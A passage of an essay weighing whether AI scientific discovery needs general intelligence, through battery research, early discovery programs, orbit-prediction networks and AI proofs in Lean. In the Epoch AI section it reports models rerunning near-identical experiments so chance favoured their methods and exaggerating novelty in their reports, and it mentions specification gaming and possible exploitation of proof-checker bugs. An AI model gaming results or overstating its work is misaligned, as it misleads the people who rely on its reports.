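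These differences affect learning as well as testing. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. He predicts that AI will solve every solvable task whose answers are easy to check. Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy's three conditions for a task that AI can practise: the system must be able to start again, make many attempts and receive a reward for success. A battery laboratory can start again with fresh powder and reward a good measurement, but it cannot make many attempts.

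Other fields have the same problem. Duraisamy (2025), in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, notes that a single experiment to determine a protein's structure with X-rays can take months and cost thousands of dollars. Zitnik and her co-authors want AI systems that can reason about an investigation for days or months and learn from biomedical tests, whose feedback they describe as sparse, delayed and noisy. They envisage AI continually reviewing hypotheses as results arrive and recording which hypothesis led to each result, while scientists choose the experiments. Laboratories have already confirmed findings from several systems, but the full loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is "still often anecdotal".

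Bisht and colleagues went further and said that current agents had no mechanism for using physical results to revise the models behind their predictions. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (October 2026) counts against this. It describes agents that designed short strands of DNA to bind to chosen targets. When tests against several targets showed that the strands were binding indiscriminately, the agents identified the cause from raw sequencing data and switched to other families of structures. The result shows that AI agents can learn from a failed experiment, but not that a system without broad training could.

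General intelligence would not make a furnace work faster. It might help a machine choose its few experiments well, which matters for the practical version of the necessity claim. But engineers can also reduce the number and cost of experiments. In *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, Hur and Lee (2026) propose an agent that uses knowledge of the field and earlier results to select informative experiments, and that predicts expensive measurements from cheaper ones. Kitano cites an analysis of more than 1,600 papers which found that commercially available robots could carry out 86–89% of the experimental protocols. Specialised neural networks can already simulate the motion of atoms almost as accurately as quantum calculations, using a fraction of the computation.

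Duraisamy thinks human judgement must always be part of scientific discovery because experiments and simulations give ambiguous results. But this ambiguity often comes from having too few measurements, or from instruments that measure several things at once. More and better measurements would reduce it, whether a person or a machine interprets them.

### Choosing the problem

The rules of chess define winning, a translator's customer supplies the text, and people chose the categories for the ImageNet vision competition. Someone looking for a better electrolyte, however, has to decide what makes one electrolyte better than another.

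Two materials from 2026 show how much depends on that decision. Evertiq's *Nytt elektrolytmaterial tar täten i kapplöpningen mot solid-state-batteriet* (2026) reports that researchers at Nagoya University reached 16.3 millisiemens per centimetre, a record for the bulk conductivity of an oxide-related solid electrolyte. A Chinese team's material reached only 0.822, but it is soft enough to maintain good contact with the electrodes, and a test battery kept 86% of its capacity after 1,000 cycles. Zhu Hanbin's article for China Science Daily, *科学家开发出晶态-非晶异质结构氧氯化物固态电解质* (朱, 2026), reports an estimated raw-material cost of $40.80 per kilogram. The conductivity figures may not be strictly comparable, since a bulk value leaves out resistance at the boundaries between grains. Even so, a program set only to maximise conductivity would have passed over the Chinese material.

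Bisht and colleagues argue that AI worsens people's choice of problems through what they call the McNamara fallacy, in which people measure what is easy to measure and treat everything else as unimportant. They cite a study of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, while the range of topics scientists collectively studied shrank by 4.63%. This evidence is about how people use AI tools, so it does not show whether a machine could choose a good problem for itself.

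Kitano does not count King's robots Adam and Eve as autonomous, because people designed both the problem and the procedure in detail. He suggests several ways a machine could choose its own problems. It might start from a very general goal and look for routes to it, extend its own earlier discoveries, extract open questions from papers or generate questions at random. The first method seems feasible within a single field, such as electrolyte research. A program could simulate a whole battery, estimate how much each improvement would extend its life or reduce its cost, and work on whichever property limited the battery most. People would still have to say how much they valued safety compared with cost, but setting such a general goal is compatible with King's fourth level of autonomy.

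The simulation would reveal only the bottlenecks that its builders had included. A shortage of some metal or a change in recycling law might matter more, and a program limited to battery chemistry would miss it. This is a better reason to want general intelligence than the size of the hypothesis space. Bisht and colleagues say that the judgement behind a good choice is hard to specify formally, but the same is true of a cat's appearance. They suggest training models on public reviews of papers and research proposals, which record experts' judgements about what is worth doing. If that worked, it would suggest that machines had lacked the data to make such choices.

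### Knowledge that nobody writes down

Experienced chemists know which published recipes tend to produce unwanted by-products, which suppliers' reagents behave inconsistently and which curves look too clean to be true. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and argued that people cannot put it fully into words. Failures are also largely missing from the literature, because journals prefer positive results. Several groups may have tried a family of electrolytes and abandoned it without publishing their results.

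In the earlier tasks, programs learned tacit knowledge without general intelligence, from labelled photographs or from games against themselves. Laboratory science offers far fewer examples to learn from, particularly of failed experiments.

Specialised systems improve when researchers supply examples of failed experiments. In 2016 Paul Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on one laboratory's archive of unpublished failed syntheses. The model chose conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds more successfully than experienced chemists did. Felix Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2022) first trained models on published chemical reactions, between 37,000 and 190,000 of each type, and none predicted outcomes well. They also took data from systematically varied experiments and altered it to favour successes, as the literature does. The correlation between predicted and actual results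 fell from 0.78 to 0.49. Training on a few thousand varied examples, including failures, improved predictions substantially.

People can also write down more of their practical knowledge than they usually do. *全固体電池材料の探索を支えるロボット実験システムを開発*, a November 2026 announcement from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, describes a robot that makes solid-state battery materials inside a sealed box. The team recorded researchers' everyday know-how, such as how to select reagents, weigh powders and order the steps, and built it into the system. The robot can process up to ten samples after a single command. It cannot yet measure their conductivity or plan the next experiment, so it is far from an artificial scientist, but it handles much of the practical work using only the know-how built into it.

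### Twelve models with similar ideas

Training on the published literature may also lead models to produce similar ideas. Bisht and colleagues ran an experiment with 12 models, three each from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. They used 50 papers about AI for materials and 52 from the journal PLOS Biology. In one task, a model read a summary of a paper's experiments and tried to recover the hypothesis behind them, so the researchers expected similar answers. In the other, it read the whole paper and proposed a new hypothesis. Each model did both tasks ten times for each paper, giving 24,480 hypotheses.

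The researchers converted each hypothesis into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. For the new hypotheses about materials papers, two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.72, and answers from different companies' models were almost as close, at 0.64. The corresponding figures for biology were 0.76 and 0.69. Hypotheses about different papers scored only 0.39 in materials and 0.30 in biology, so the higher scores can't be explained by a general resemblance among scientific sentences.

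They also estimated how many distinct ideas a set of ten hypotheses contained. Taking one hypothesis from each of ten models, instead of all ten from one model, added less than one distinct idea. The number rose from 2.9 to 3.6 for a materials paper and from 2.6 to 3.1 for biology.

Bisht and colleagues suspect that companies cause some of this convergence when they train models to give answers that human raters prefer. The experiment does not establish the cause, because it did not compare models before and after such training. The instructions to write a single sentence based on a gap identified in the paper may also have contributed. The experiment also had no human comparison group, and ten scientists who read the same paper might have noticed the same gap.

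The researchers do not rule out AI scientists. They accept that autonomous discovery is more feasible in mathematics, and for the natural sciences they call for changes such as training against simulators, recording failed hypotheses and giving systems a lasting, revisable record of their beliefs. None of these changes requires a system to know about every field. The April 2026 study they cite only partly supports their view that larger models and better tools will not be enough. The choice of underlying model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in agents' success and the surrounding tools for only 1.5%, so better models might still help a good deal.

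### Feature by feature

Specialised systems can largely handle translation and vision, even though neither task has exact rules. But the earlier tasks had resources that made up for their difficulties: abundant examples for translation and vision, and a perfect simulator for chess and Go. The search for electrolytes has neither, which makes it harder for every kind of machine. The best arguments that discovery requires general intelligence are that it needs new concepts and that the importance of some problems depends on events outside the field.

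| Feature | Chess and Go | Translation | Vision | Search for an electrolyte | What the difference calls for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | Finite and fully defined | Unlimited sentences from a known vocabulary | A fixed list of labels, but open-ended for whole scenes | Unlimited recipes from known elements; explanations may need new concepts | Better sampling for materials; perhaps general intelligence for new concepts |
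| Descriptions | Exact | Often ambiguous | Noisy and varied | Incomplete and sometimes wrong | Better instruments and repeated tests |
| Checking an answer | Immediate and almost free | Cheap but imperfect comparison with human translations | Cheap comparison with human labels | Hours for a calculation, months for a synthesis | Cheaper tests and more accurate simulations |
| Choice of problem | The rules set the goal | The customer supplies the text | People choose the labels | Someone must decide which property matters most | Knowledge of the field; perhaps general intelligence when outside events matter |
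| Unwritten knowledge | Programs can practise against themselves | Programs learn from existing translations | Programs learn from labelled photographs | Few records of practical skill or failure | More data, especially about failures |

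## Whether machines can introduce new concepts

Explaining why a battery electrolyte works may require a concept that chemists do not yet have. Conceptual innovation means introducing a concept that a field's existing vocabulary cannot express. An ontology change alters the kinds of things that exist according to a theory, as when chemists replaced phlogiston with oxygen.

### Combinations, concepts and frameworks

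New ideas in science differ in how much they change. Some combine known concepts. Kepler's third law, for example, connects the planets' distances and periods, which astronomers had long discussed. Others add a concept to an otherwise unchanged framework, as when Georg Ohm explained electric currents by the resistance of wires. A new framework changes much more. Antoine Lavoisier's chemistry, for example, changed which substances counted as elements and what chemists had to measure.

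The boundary between combining old concepts and introducing a new one is not sharp. As Lauman-Lairson notes, J. J. Thomson thought of the electron as a tiny particle with a negative charge. That description used only existing terms, but the electron was a new kind of thing in physics.

Machines could introduce modest new concepts by the early 1980s. A later version of BACON, the program that found Kepler's third law in a table, received measurements of the current in several wires attached to several batteries, but no numbers describing the wires or batteries themselves. The figures below are invented.

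| | Wire X | Wire Y | Wire Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current with battery A | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Current with battery B | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The program gives the wires the numbers 2, 3 and 5, which are their currents with battery A. It then finds that the current with battery B is always twice the wire's number, so it gives battery B the number 2 and battery A the number 1. Every current equals the battery's number multiplied by the wire's. Physicists call the battery's number voltage and the wire's number conductance (the inverse of resistance), and the formula is Ohm's law.

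Neither quantity was in the data. But BACON's developers had already distinguished wires from batteries, and they had written the rule that assigns a number to an object when nothing else explains its behaviour. The program added concepts to a framework that people had set up.

### How STAHLp nearly found oxygen

Chemists in the 18th century believed that a substance called phlogiston escaped when something burned. They thought a metal also lost phlogiston when it turned into a powder called a calx, which we now call an oxide. Rose and Langley (1986), in *Chemical Discovery as Belief Revision*, described STAHLp, a program that works out what substances consist of from a list of reactions. They gave it two beliefs:

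1. Mercury → calx of mercury + phlogiston
2. Calx of mercury → mercury + oxygen

The first is the phlogiston theory's account of how mercury forms a calx. The second is what Joseph Priestley observed in the 1770s, when he heated the calx and collected a colourless gas.

STAHLp concludes from the first belief that mercury consists of calx and phlogiston. It substitutes these for mercury in the second belief and gets "calx → calx + phlogiston + oxygen". It then cancels the calx on both sides, which leaves phlogiston and oxygen coming from nothing. The program treats this as a contradiction and looks for changes to the original beliefs that would prevent it. The penalty for a change is the number of conclusions that depend on the altered beliefs, including the contradiction itself.

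| Repair | Revised belief | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Priestley missed phlogiston and oxygen in his starting material | Calx + phlogiston + oxygen → mercury + oxygen | 1 |
| Priestley missed phlogiston and imagined the oxygen | Calx + phlogiston → mercury | 1 |
| Earlier chemists missed oxygen and imagined the phlogiston | Mercury + oxygen → calx | 2 |
| Chemists imagined both substances | Mercury → calx, and calx → mercury | 2 |

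Lavoisier's answer is the third repair. STAHLp chooses the repair with the lowest cost, or picks at random if tied, so it kept phlogiston. The costs in the original paper rule out Battleday and Gershman's claim that it chose the oxygen repair. Rose and Langley say that the program shows how Lavoisier might have thought of his hypothesis but not why he pursued it. If they had included more of the beliefs that chemists then based on phlogiston, the oxygen repair would have had an even higher cost. They suggested that a future version could remember rejected repairs, count how often each one came up again, and adopt one when the evidence for it outweighed the evidence for the existing belief.

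Even if STAHLp had chosen oxygen, it would only have made a new combination of existing names. The word "oxygen" was in its input from the start, and the repair moves names from one side of a reaction to the other. Lavoisier's contemporaries, by contrast, had to change their framework to accept the same statement.

An earlier program, STAHL, did introduce a new term. To resolve the same contradiction, it treated the two beliefs as concerning different substances and renamed one of the substances "calx-of-mercury-proper". This removed the contradiction without explaining anything. A program can easily produce a new term, but determining whether the term is worth having is much harder for it.

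### What Lavoisier had to create

Battleday and Gershman describe how much the makers of STAHLp had settled in advance. The program accepts any named substance as an ingredient in a reaction. Chemists in continental Europe regarded ordinary substances as mixtures of basic principles such as earth, water and fire, and did not think that air could combine chemically with anything. They would not have accepted "oxygen" as an ingredient, so Lavoisier first had to establish gas as a type of chemical substance.

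The program also relies on the assumption that nothing can come from nothing. Many chemists of Lavoisier's time believed that substances could disappear, and cited diamond and phlogiston as examples. They weighed solids and liquids but did not usually measure the surrounding air, so their totals seldom balanced. Lavoisier compared the weight of everything before and after a reaction, including the gases. When the weights differed, he concluded that there were several kinds of air with different densities, and he developed equipment to measure them.

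Choosing the evidence was also part of the work. STAHLp received two tidy statements, but the real evidence was confusing. Lead, for example, gained weight when it formed a calx, while results for other metals were inconclusive or even negative.

David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter made a general version of this criticism in 1992. They argued that programs such as BACON and STAHLp succeed because people who already know the answer choose the relevant data and express it in the right terms. They pointed out that Kepler would hardly have needed 13 years if someone had given him a list of distances and periods and told him to find a formula.

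Simon and Langley had good answers to part of this. Most of the students in Simon's experiment failed to find Kepler's law even with the right two columns, so the remaining search is not trivial. The programs' rules were also not designed only to reach correct answers. *A Theory of Historical Discovery* (Zytkow and Simon, 1986) reported that the same mechanisms in STAHL accounted for both the phlogiston theory and Lavoisier's oxygen theory. STAHLp reproduced a mistake by two French chemists, who thought potassium was a compound containing hydrogen. With small changes, it also inferred that a hydrogen molecule has two atoms and a water molecule has two atoms of hydrogen and one of oxygen.

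These results show that the rules were fairly general within chemistry, but they do not answer the objection about how people presented the problem. STAHL could reproduce Lavoisier's conclusions only if its makers supplied the premise that oxygen gas consisted of an "oxygen principle" and caloric, a supposed substance of heat. STAHLp did not need this premise, but it still relied on its makers' list of substances. Simon did not claim to have resolved this objection.

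It would also be unfair to expect a machine to change a framework in one step. Historians now see the change in chemistry as more gradual than they once did, according to the SHiPS Resource Center. Lavoisier's contemporaries recognised problems with his theories of acids and heat, and many chemists went on defending phlogiston after oxygen was discovered. Priestley had collected the gas but regarded it as air with very little phlogiston in it. Hasok Chang argues in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* that no theory of scientific method has managed to explain the change as most philosophers understand it. If he is right, nobody can yet specify what a machine would have to do to repeat the change, or say with confidence that doing so requires general intelligence.

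### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Neural networks might avoid the objection to STAHLp, because they can form their own internal representations from raw data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicted orbits would also acquire the concept of gravitational force. They simulated ten million solar systems, recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems it had not seen.

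The researchers next trained the network to predict the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the recorded points, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. They then repeated this with thousands of simulated systems and used another program to find a formula that matched the predicted forces. Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. Five samples of the network's predictions gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) and did not depend on distance. When the predictions came from a simple predictor that worked directly from the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

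That network was a specialised system, but general-purpose models did badly too. Vafa and colleagues gave 450 positions from each of five solar systems to OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They included the force at ten of the positions but labelled it only as an "outcome". Most of the models' predictions for the other positions were poor. The training data for all three included a great deal about Newton, so the models had the concept of gravity but failed to recognise that it applied.

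The same study suggests why prediction alone may not lead to the right concepts. Some networks learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong but produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. The network had apparently learned about as much of the position as its original task required.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure with orbits to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a starting code unrelated to the others. The network therefore had to learn which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly, so it could hardly find a law that depends on distance.

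Liu and colleagues gave their network ordinary numerical coordinates and added noise during training so it would learn to tolerate small errors. They varied how many past positions the network received. With 100 positions, its internal activity accurately encoded the shape of the planet's ellipse, much as Kepler would have described it, whereas with only the last two it accurately encoded the gravitational force. The version with 100 positions made better predictions, so rewarding a system only for prediction would not have favored Newton's concept over Kepler's.

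This result shows that a narrow network can represent force without anyone telling it what force is. But the researchers already knew that Newton's laws need only two successive positions, and they knew to look for force inside the network. The network did not state a law, and Liu and colleagues say an autonomous physicist would need another mechanism to extract one. The objection to STAHLp therefore still applies, though less strongly, because limiting a network to recent positions reveals much less of the answer than supplying a list of the right chemical substances.

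### Hassabis's 1911 test

Demis Hassabis has proposed testing for general intelligence by training a model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The theory describes gravity as the curvature of space and time, so success would mean that a machine had created a new framework.

The test would still give the model a good deal of help. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity, proposed that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and calculated that the Sun should bend starlight. Mathematicians had already developed the geometry of curved spaces. The examiner would also have to choose the question. If the examiner asked the model to reconcile gravity with special relativity, the model would not have to find the problem itself.

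Researchers have trained models on old texts alone. Ranke-4B, for example, is a family of small language models whose earliest version has a training cutoff of 1913. Its makers intended it for research on history and society, not as a test of discovery. Far less text survives from before 1911 than companies use to train a leading model today, so a model's failure to make a discovery might only mean that it had too little to learn from. Researchers would also have to check any success, because a modern preface or a wrongly dated scan in the training data could contain the answer.

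A model trained on everything written before 1911 would be a general-purpose model, so its success would not show whether discovery requires general intelligence. A better test would use a model trained only on the physics and mathematics of the period, provided it could do little else.

### Epoch AI's invention test

The research group Epoch AI set a more modest task that researchers could actually run, described in Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). Epoch asked two models to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither of the two models had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access, and had to choose its own ideas, run the experiments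 and interpret the results.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement over the starting method. A more generous calculation gives 35%, but it ignores how much Sol's method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance variation would make their methods look better, and their reports exaggerated how new the methods were.

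As its name suggests, SDPO combines self-distillation with policy optimisation, both of which researchers already used. The method the models failed to match was therefore closer to a new combination of known ideas than to a new framework.

However, inventing the method was only part of the difficulty. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to build it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither fully matched the original result. If models struggle even when they know the idea, their failure without it can't be attributed solely to an inability to form new concepts.

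The comparison is also harsh because it sets each model's one project against a human project known to have succeeded. Most human researchers with the same time and equipment would probably not have invented anything as good as SDPO either. A fairer comparison would give the same task to a group of researchers who had not seen the paper.

Other recent tests have had mixed results. The AI company Prime Intellect had several models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, do AI research without internet access. None produced a fundamentally new method, and the methods that worked best all resembled published ones. By contrast, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable introduced new ideas in a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. Two older models, Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, made mostly minor changes, such as shortening the training schedule.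 Whether AI has had new ideas in mathematics is a separate question, because a proof can be correct without containing a new idea.

### Prizes that did not need a new framework

Einstein received his 1921 Nobel prize especially for his law of the photoelectric effect, which describes how light knocks electrons out of a metal. He never won one for relativity. Nobel committees have rewarded some new frameworks, but also many discoveries that fitted existing ones.

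| Discovery | Prize | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| A method of copying DNA, the polymerase chain reaction | Chemistry, 1993 | A combination of known techniques |
| Superconductivity in ceramics | Physics, 1987 | A known effect in an unexpected material |
| Bacteria that cause stomach ulcers | Medicine, 2005 | A familiar kind of cause for a familiar disease |
| Artemisinin, a malaria drug | Medicine, 2015 | A compound from a plant already used as medicine |
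| Prions, which cause some brain diseases | Medicine, 1997 | The concept of an infectious agent made only of protein |
| Energy quanta | Physics, 1918 | The beginning of a new framework, quantum theory |

In 1986, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller reported a ceramic that carried current without resistance at a higher temperature than any known superconductor. They won the Nobel Prize in Physics the following year, although physicists had no agreed explanation for the result. A machine that searched only for better superconductors could have made the same discovery without introducing a new concept.

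A discovery can require wide knowledge even when it needs no new concept. Tu Youyou's team tested more than 380 extracts from about 200 Chinese herbs. Extracts of sweet wormwood gave inconsistent results until Tu read a fourth-century text that recommended soaking the plant in cold water. She suspected that heat was destroying the active substance, and an extract made at a lower temperature worked. A program that knew only modern chemistry might have tried different temperatures, but it would not have had this clue.

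The ulcer discovery presents another difficulty. Doctors knew about bacteria and ulcers, but most blamed ulcers on stress and excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren had to take seriously an explanation that their profession had largely dismissed. A machine that always chose the smallest revision, as STAHLp did, would probably have kept the accepted explanation.

These examples do not show what share of prizes depended on new concepts, and a fair count would be difficult because what counts as a new concept is so vague. But a claim that general intelligence is necessary only for introducing new frameworks would leave out discoveries like the ceramic superconductors.

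### Whether failure shows a lack of generality

These models may have failed because none of them has general intelligence, as defenders of the necessity claim can argue, but the tests do not establish this. General-purpose models failed both to recognise gravitational force and to match SDPO, so their breadth was not enough. It is unclear from the results whether more breadth would have helped or whether they lacked something else, such as better judgement about experiments.

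People with general intelligence sometimes fail to produce new concepts too. Many chemists held on to phlogiston for years. If general intelligence does not reliably produce new concepts, a machine's failure to produce one is weak evidence that it lacks general intelligence.

The orbit experiments are the best evidence that what a system lacks can be something narrower than general intelligence. Liu and colleagues' network came to represent force after they changed how it received positions, added noise and gave it less of the past. They did not train it on other subjects or a wider range of tasks. A defender of the claim can reply that the researchers used their own general intelligence to choose those changes. To answer that, someone would have to build a narrow system that found such changes itself and then output the law.

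## Mathematical research as a test

Mathematical research requires no laboratory work or clinical trials, and a computer can check every step of a finished proof. If a machine fails at this research, slow experiments and faulty data cannot be the reason.

A specialised system has its best chance in mathematics, because it can practise proofs much as AlphaZero practised chess, using a checker to verify which attempts succeed. If no specialised system could do original mathematics even with this advantage, that would lend considerable support to the necessity claim.

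Success in mathematics would reveal less about other sciences. A theorem either follows from its axioms or doesn't, but a theory of Parkinson's disease can fit every available measurement and still be false. Mathematicians have also compiled long lists of open problems, many stated exactly, so a machine can begin without working out what the question is.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type, which is a kind of specification, and a proof as an object that meets it. For example, a proof that all multiples of 4 are even is a function. It takes a number and a proof that the number is a multiple of 4, and returns a proof that the number is even. To prove that 12 is even, one applies the function to 12 and a proof that 12 is a multiple of 4. A small program called the kernel checks that each input has the type the function requires, so it would reject a proof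 about 8 in place of the one about 12. Long proofs contain enormous numbers of such steps, and the kernel checks them the same way whether a person or a machine wrote them.

Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems. Until recently, people had to translate their proofs into Lean or a similar language by hand. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic's AI agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of code. By November they could do it in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

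A proof described as "checked in Lean" may still not establish the intended result. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, sets out four questions to ask about AI-generated Lean code: whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean.

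A human reader usually has to answer the first question. Buzzard gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample and the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement, but nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes a statement much easier than intended is more dangerous, because an AI might prove the easier version. The risk grows with the number of definitions. When the company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, its statement relied on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases.

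Bugs in the kernel are a smaller worry. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike of them in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people feared that an AI agent might exploit a bug to avoid writing a real proof, but Breitner had not seen one try unless told to. He wrote a checker called con-leche that comes with a proof of its own reliability, and people can run the same Lean proof through several independent checkers.

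Even a sound Lean proof may not support the written proof published with it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found such a mismatch in one of OpenAI's best-known results. In such a case the theorem is correct, but readers can't rely on the written proof to explain why. No proof checker can test whether a theorem matters or contains a new idea.

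### From specialised provers to general-purpose models

The early AI provers for Lean worked on little besides competition problems. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) describes a neural network that solved various high-school competition problems, including two adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof went much further. At the 2024 Olympiad it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, while a companion program for geometry solved a fourth. Together they earned enough points for a silver medal. AlphaProof used a neural network to suggest the next steps of a proof, a search to explore them and Lean to reject the invalid ones. Training then made the network more likely to suggest the steps found in successful proofs. For a difficult problem, AlphaProof generated many variations and trained on them until it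 could solve the original.

AlphaProof could only prove or disprove statements in Lean, so it was a specialised system. But it had help from Gemini, a general-purpose model that DeepMind used to translate about a million practice problems into Lean. People translated the Olympiad problems, and some solutions took up to three days, far longer than the contestants had.

A year later general-purpose models did better. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that several AI models solved five of the six problems at the July 2025 Olympiad. Those from OpenAI and Google DeepMind were language models that wrote their proofs in English within the contestants' time limit. Aristotle, a system the company Harmonic built for mathematics, still matched their score, with proofs in Lean. But Olympiad problems have known answers, and it was unclear how much the scores implied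 about research.

Researchers can have language models write proofs in Lean, a formal language whose proof checker rejects their mistakes. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, tried this on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Their best agent solved nine, or about 2.5%, without human help. These solutions were new, whereas some earlier claims of AI success on Erdős's problems turned out to involve answers already in the literature.

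### From Erdős to Navier–Stokes

On 20 May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a much better-known conjecture of Erdős's. In 1946 he asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For example, four points can form two equilateral triangles that share a side of length one, so five of their six pairs are one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the greatest possible number of such pairs grows barely faster than *n*, eventually falling below *n*^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the model found an infinite family of arrangements with *n*^(1+δ) such pairs.

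OpenAI solved ten more open problems in August with an early version of its Astra model. According to a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the computation used to find all the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at OpenAI's prices for another of its models.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that some quantity such as its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's model proved that a blowup can happen when a smooth external force acts on the fluid, a case that the official problem allows. According to Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, the Lean proof of this result does not match the written one.

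Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were working on a rival proof. At about the same time, they announced blowups for several related equations, with considerable help from AI. Tao (2026) explained that they had extended a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which repeatedly adds small, rapid ripples to a flow. The slower motion amplifies these ripples until they dominate. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved a stronger Navier–Stokes result, with no external force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao noted that their proof followed one of the expected paths. AI did much of the work, but human mathematicians had already proposed the general approach.

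### OpenAI's October release

OpenAI published 722 papers on 6 October, grouped into 372 sets of related results. A set can contain a main finding, supporting arguments or alternative proofs, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced results for roughly 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. The claimed full solutions cover about 6% of the problems attempted.

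Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) gives the number of results as 377. The difference may be because the collection changed after its release, since one of the papers Leech and colleagues link to is dated 7 October.

Estimates of how much of the work came with Lean proofs also vary. Leech and colleagues put the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42%, while Quanta Magazine reports that about a third had formal proofs. Buzzard found some Lean code with around 45% of the papers. He counted 290 theorems with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

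Within days, OpenAI withdrew three papers and repaired 14 others. The three withdrawn papers contained a sign error, and none had a Lean proof. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in advanced mathematics. In November, Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet checked many of the Lean proofs against all four of his questions, though he had no reason to expect any of them to fail.

OpenAI said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000.

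A 9% success rate is excellent when attempts are this quick and a computer can check many of the answers. It would be far less useful in a laboratory. If each attempt had been a three-month synthesis of a battery material, one machine would have needed 1,000 years to make 4,000 attempts.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The year's most striking results concern prime numbers. Bernhard Riemann studied a function now called the zeta function, which begins as the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … and extends to almost all complex numbers *s*. Its zeros, the values of *s* at which it equals zero, determine how evenly the primes are spread. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the zeros all have a real part between 0 and 1. In 1859 Riemann conjectured that this real part is always 1/2.

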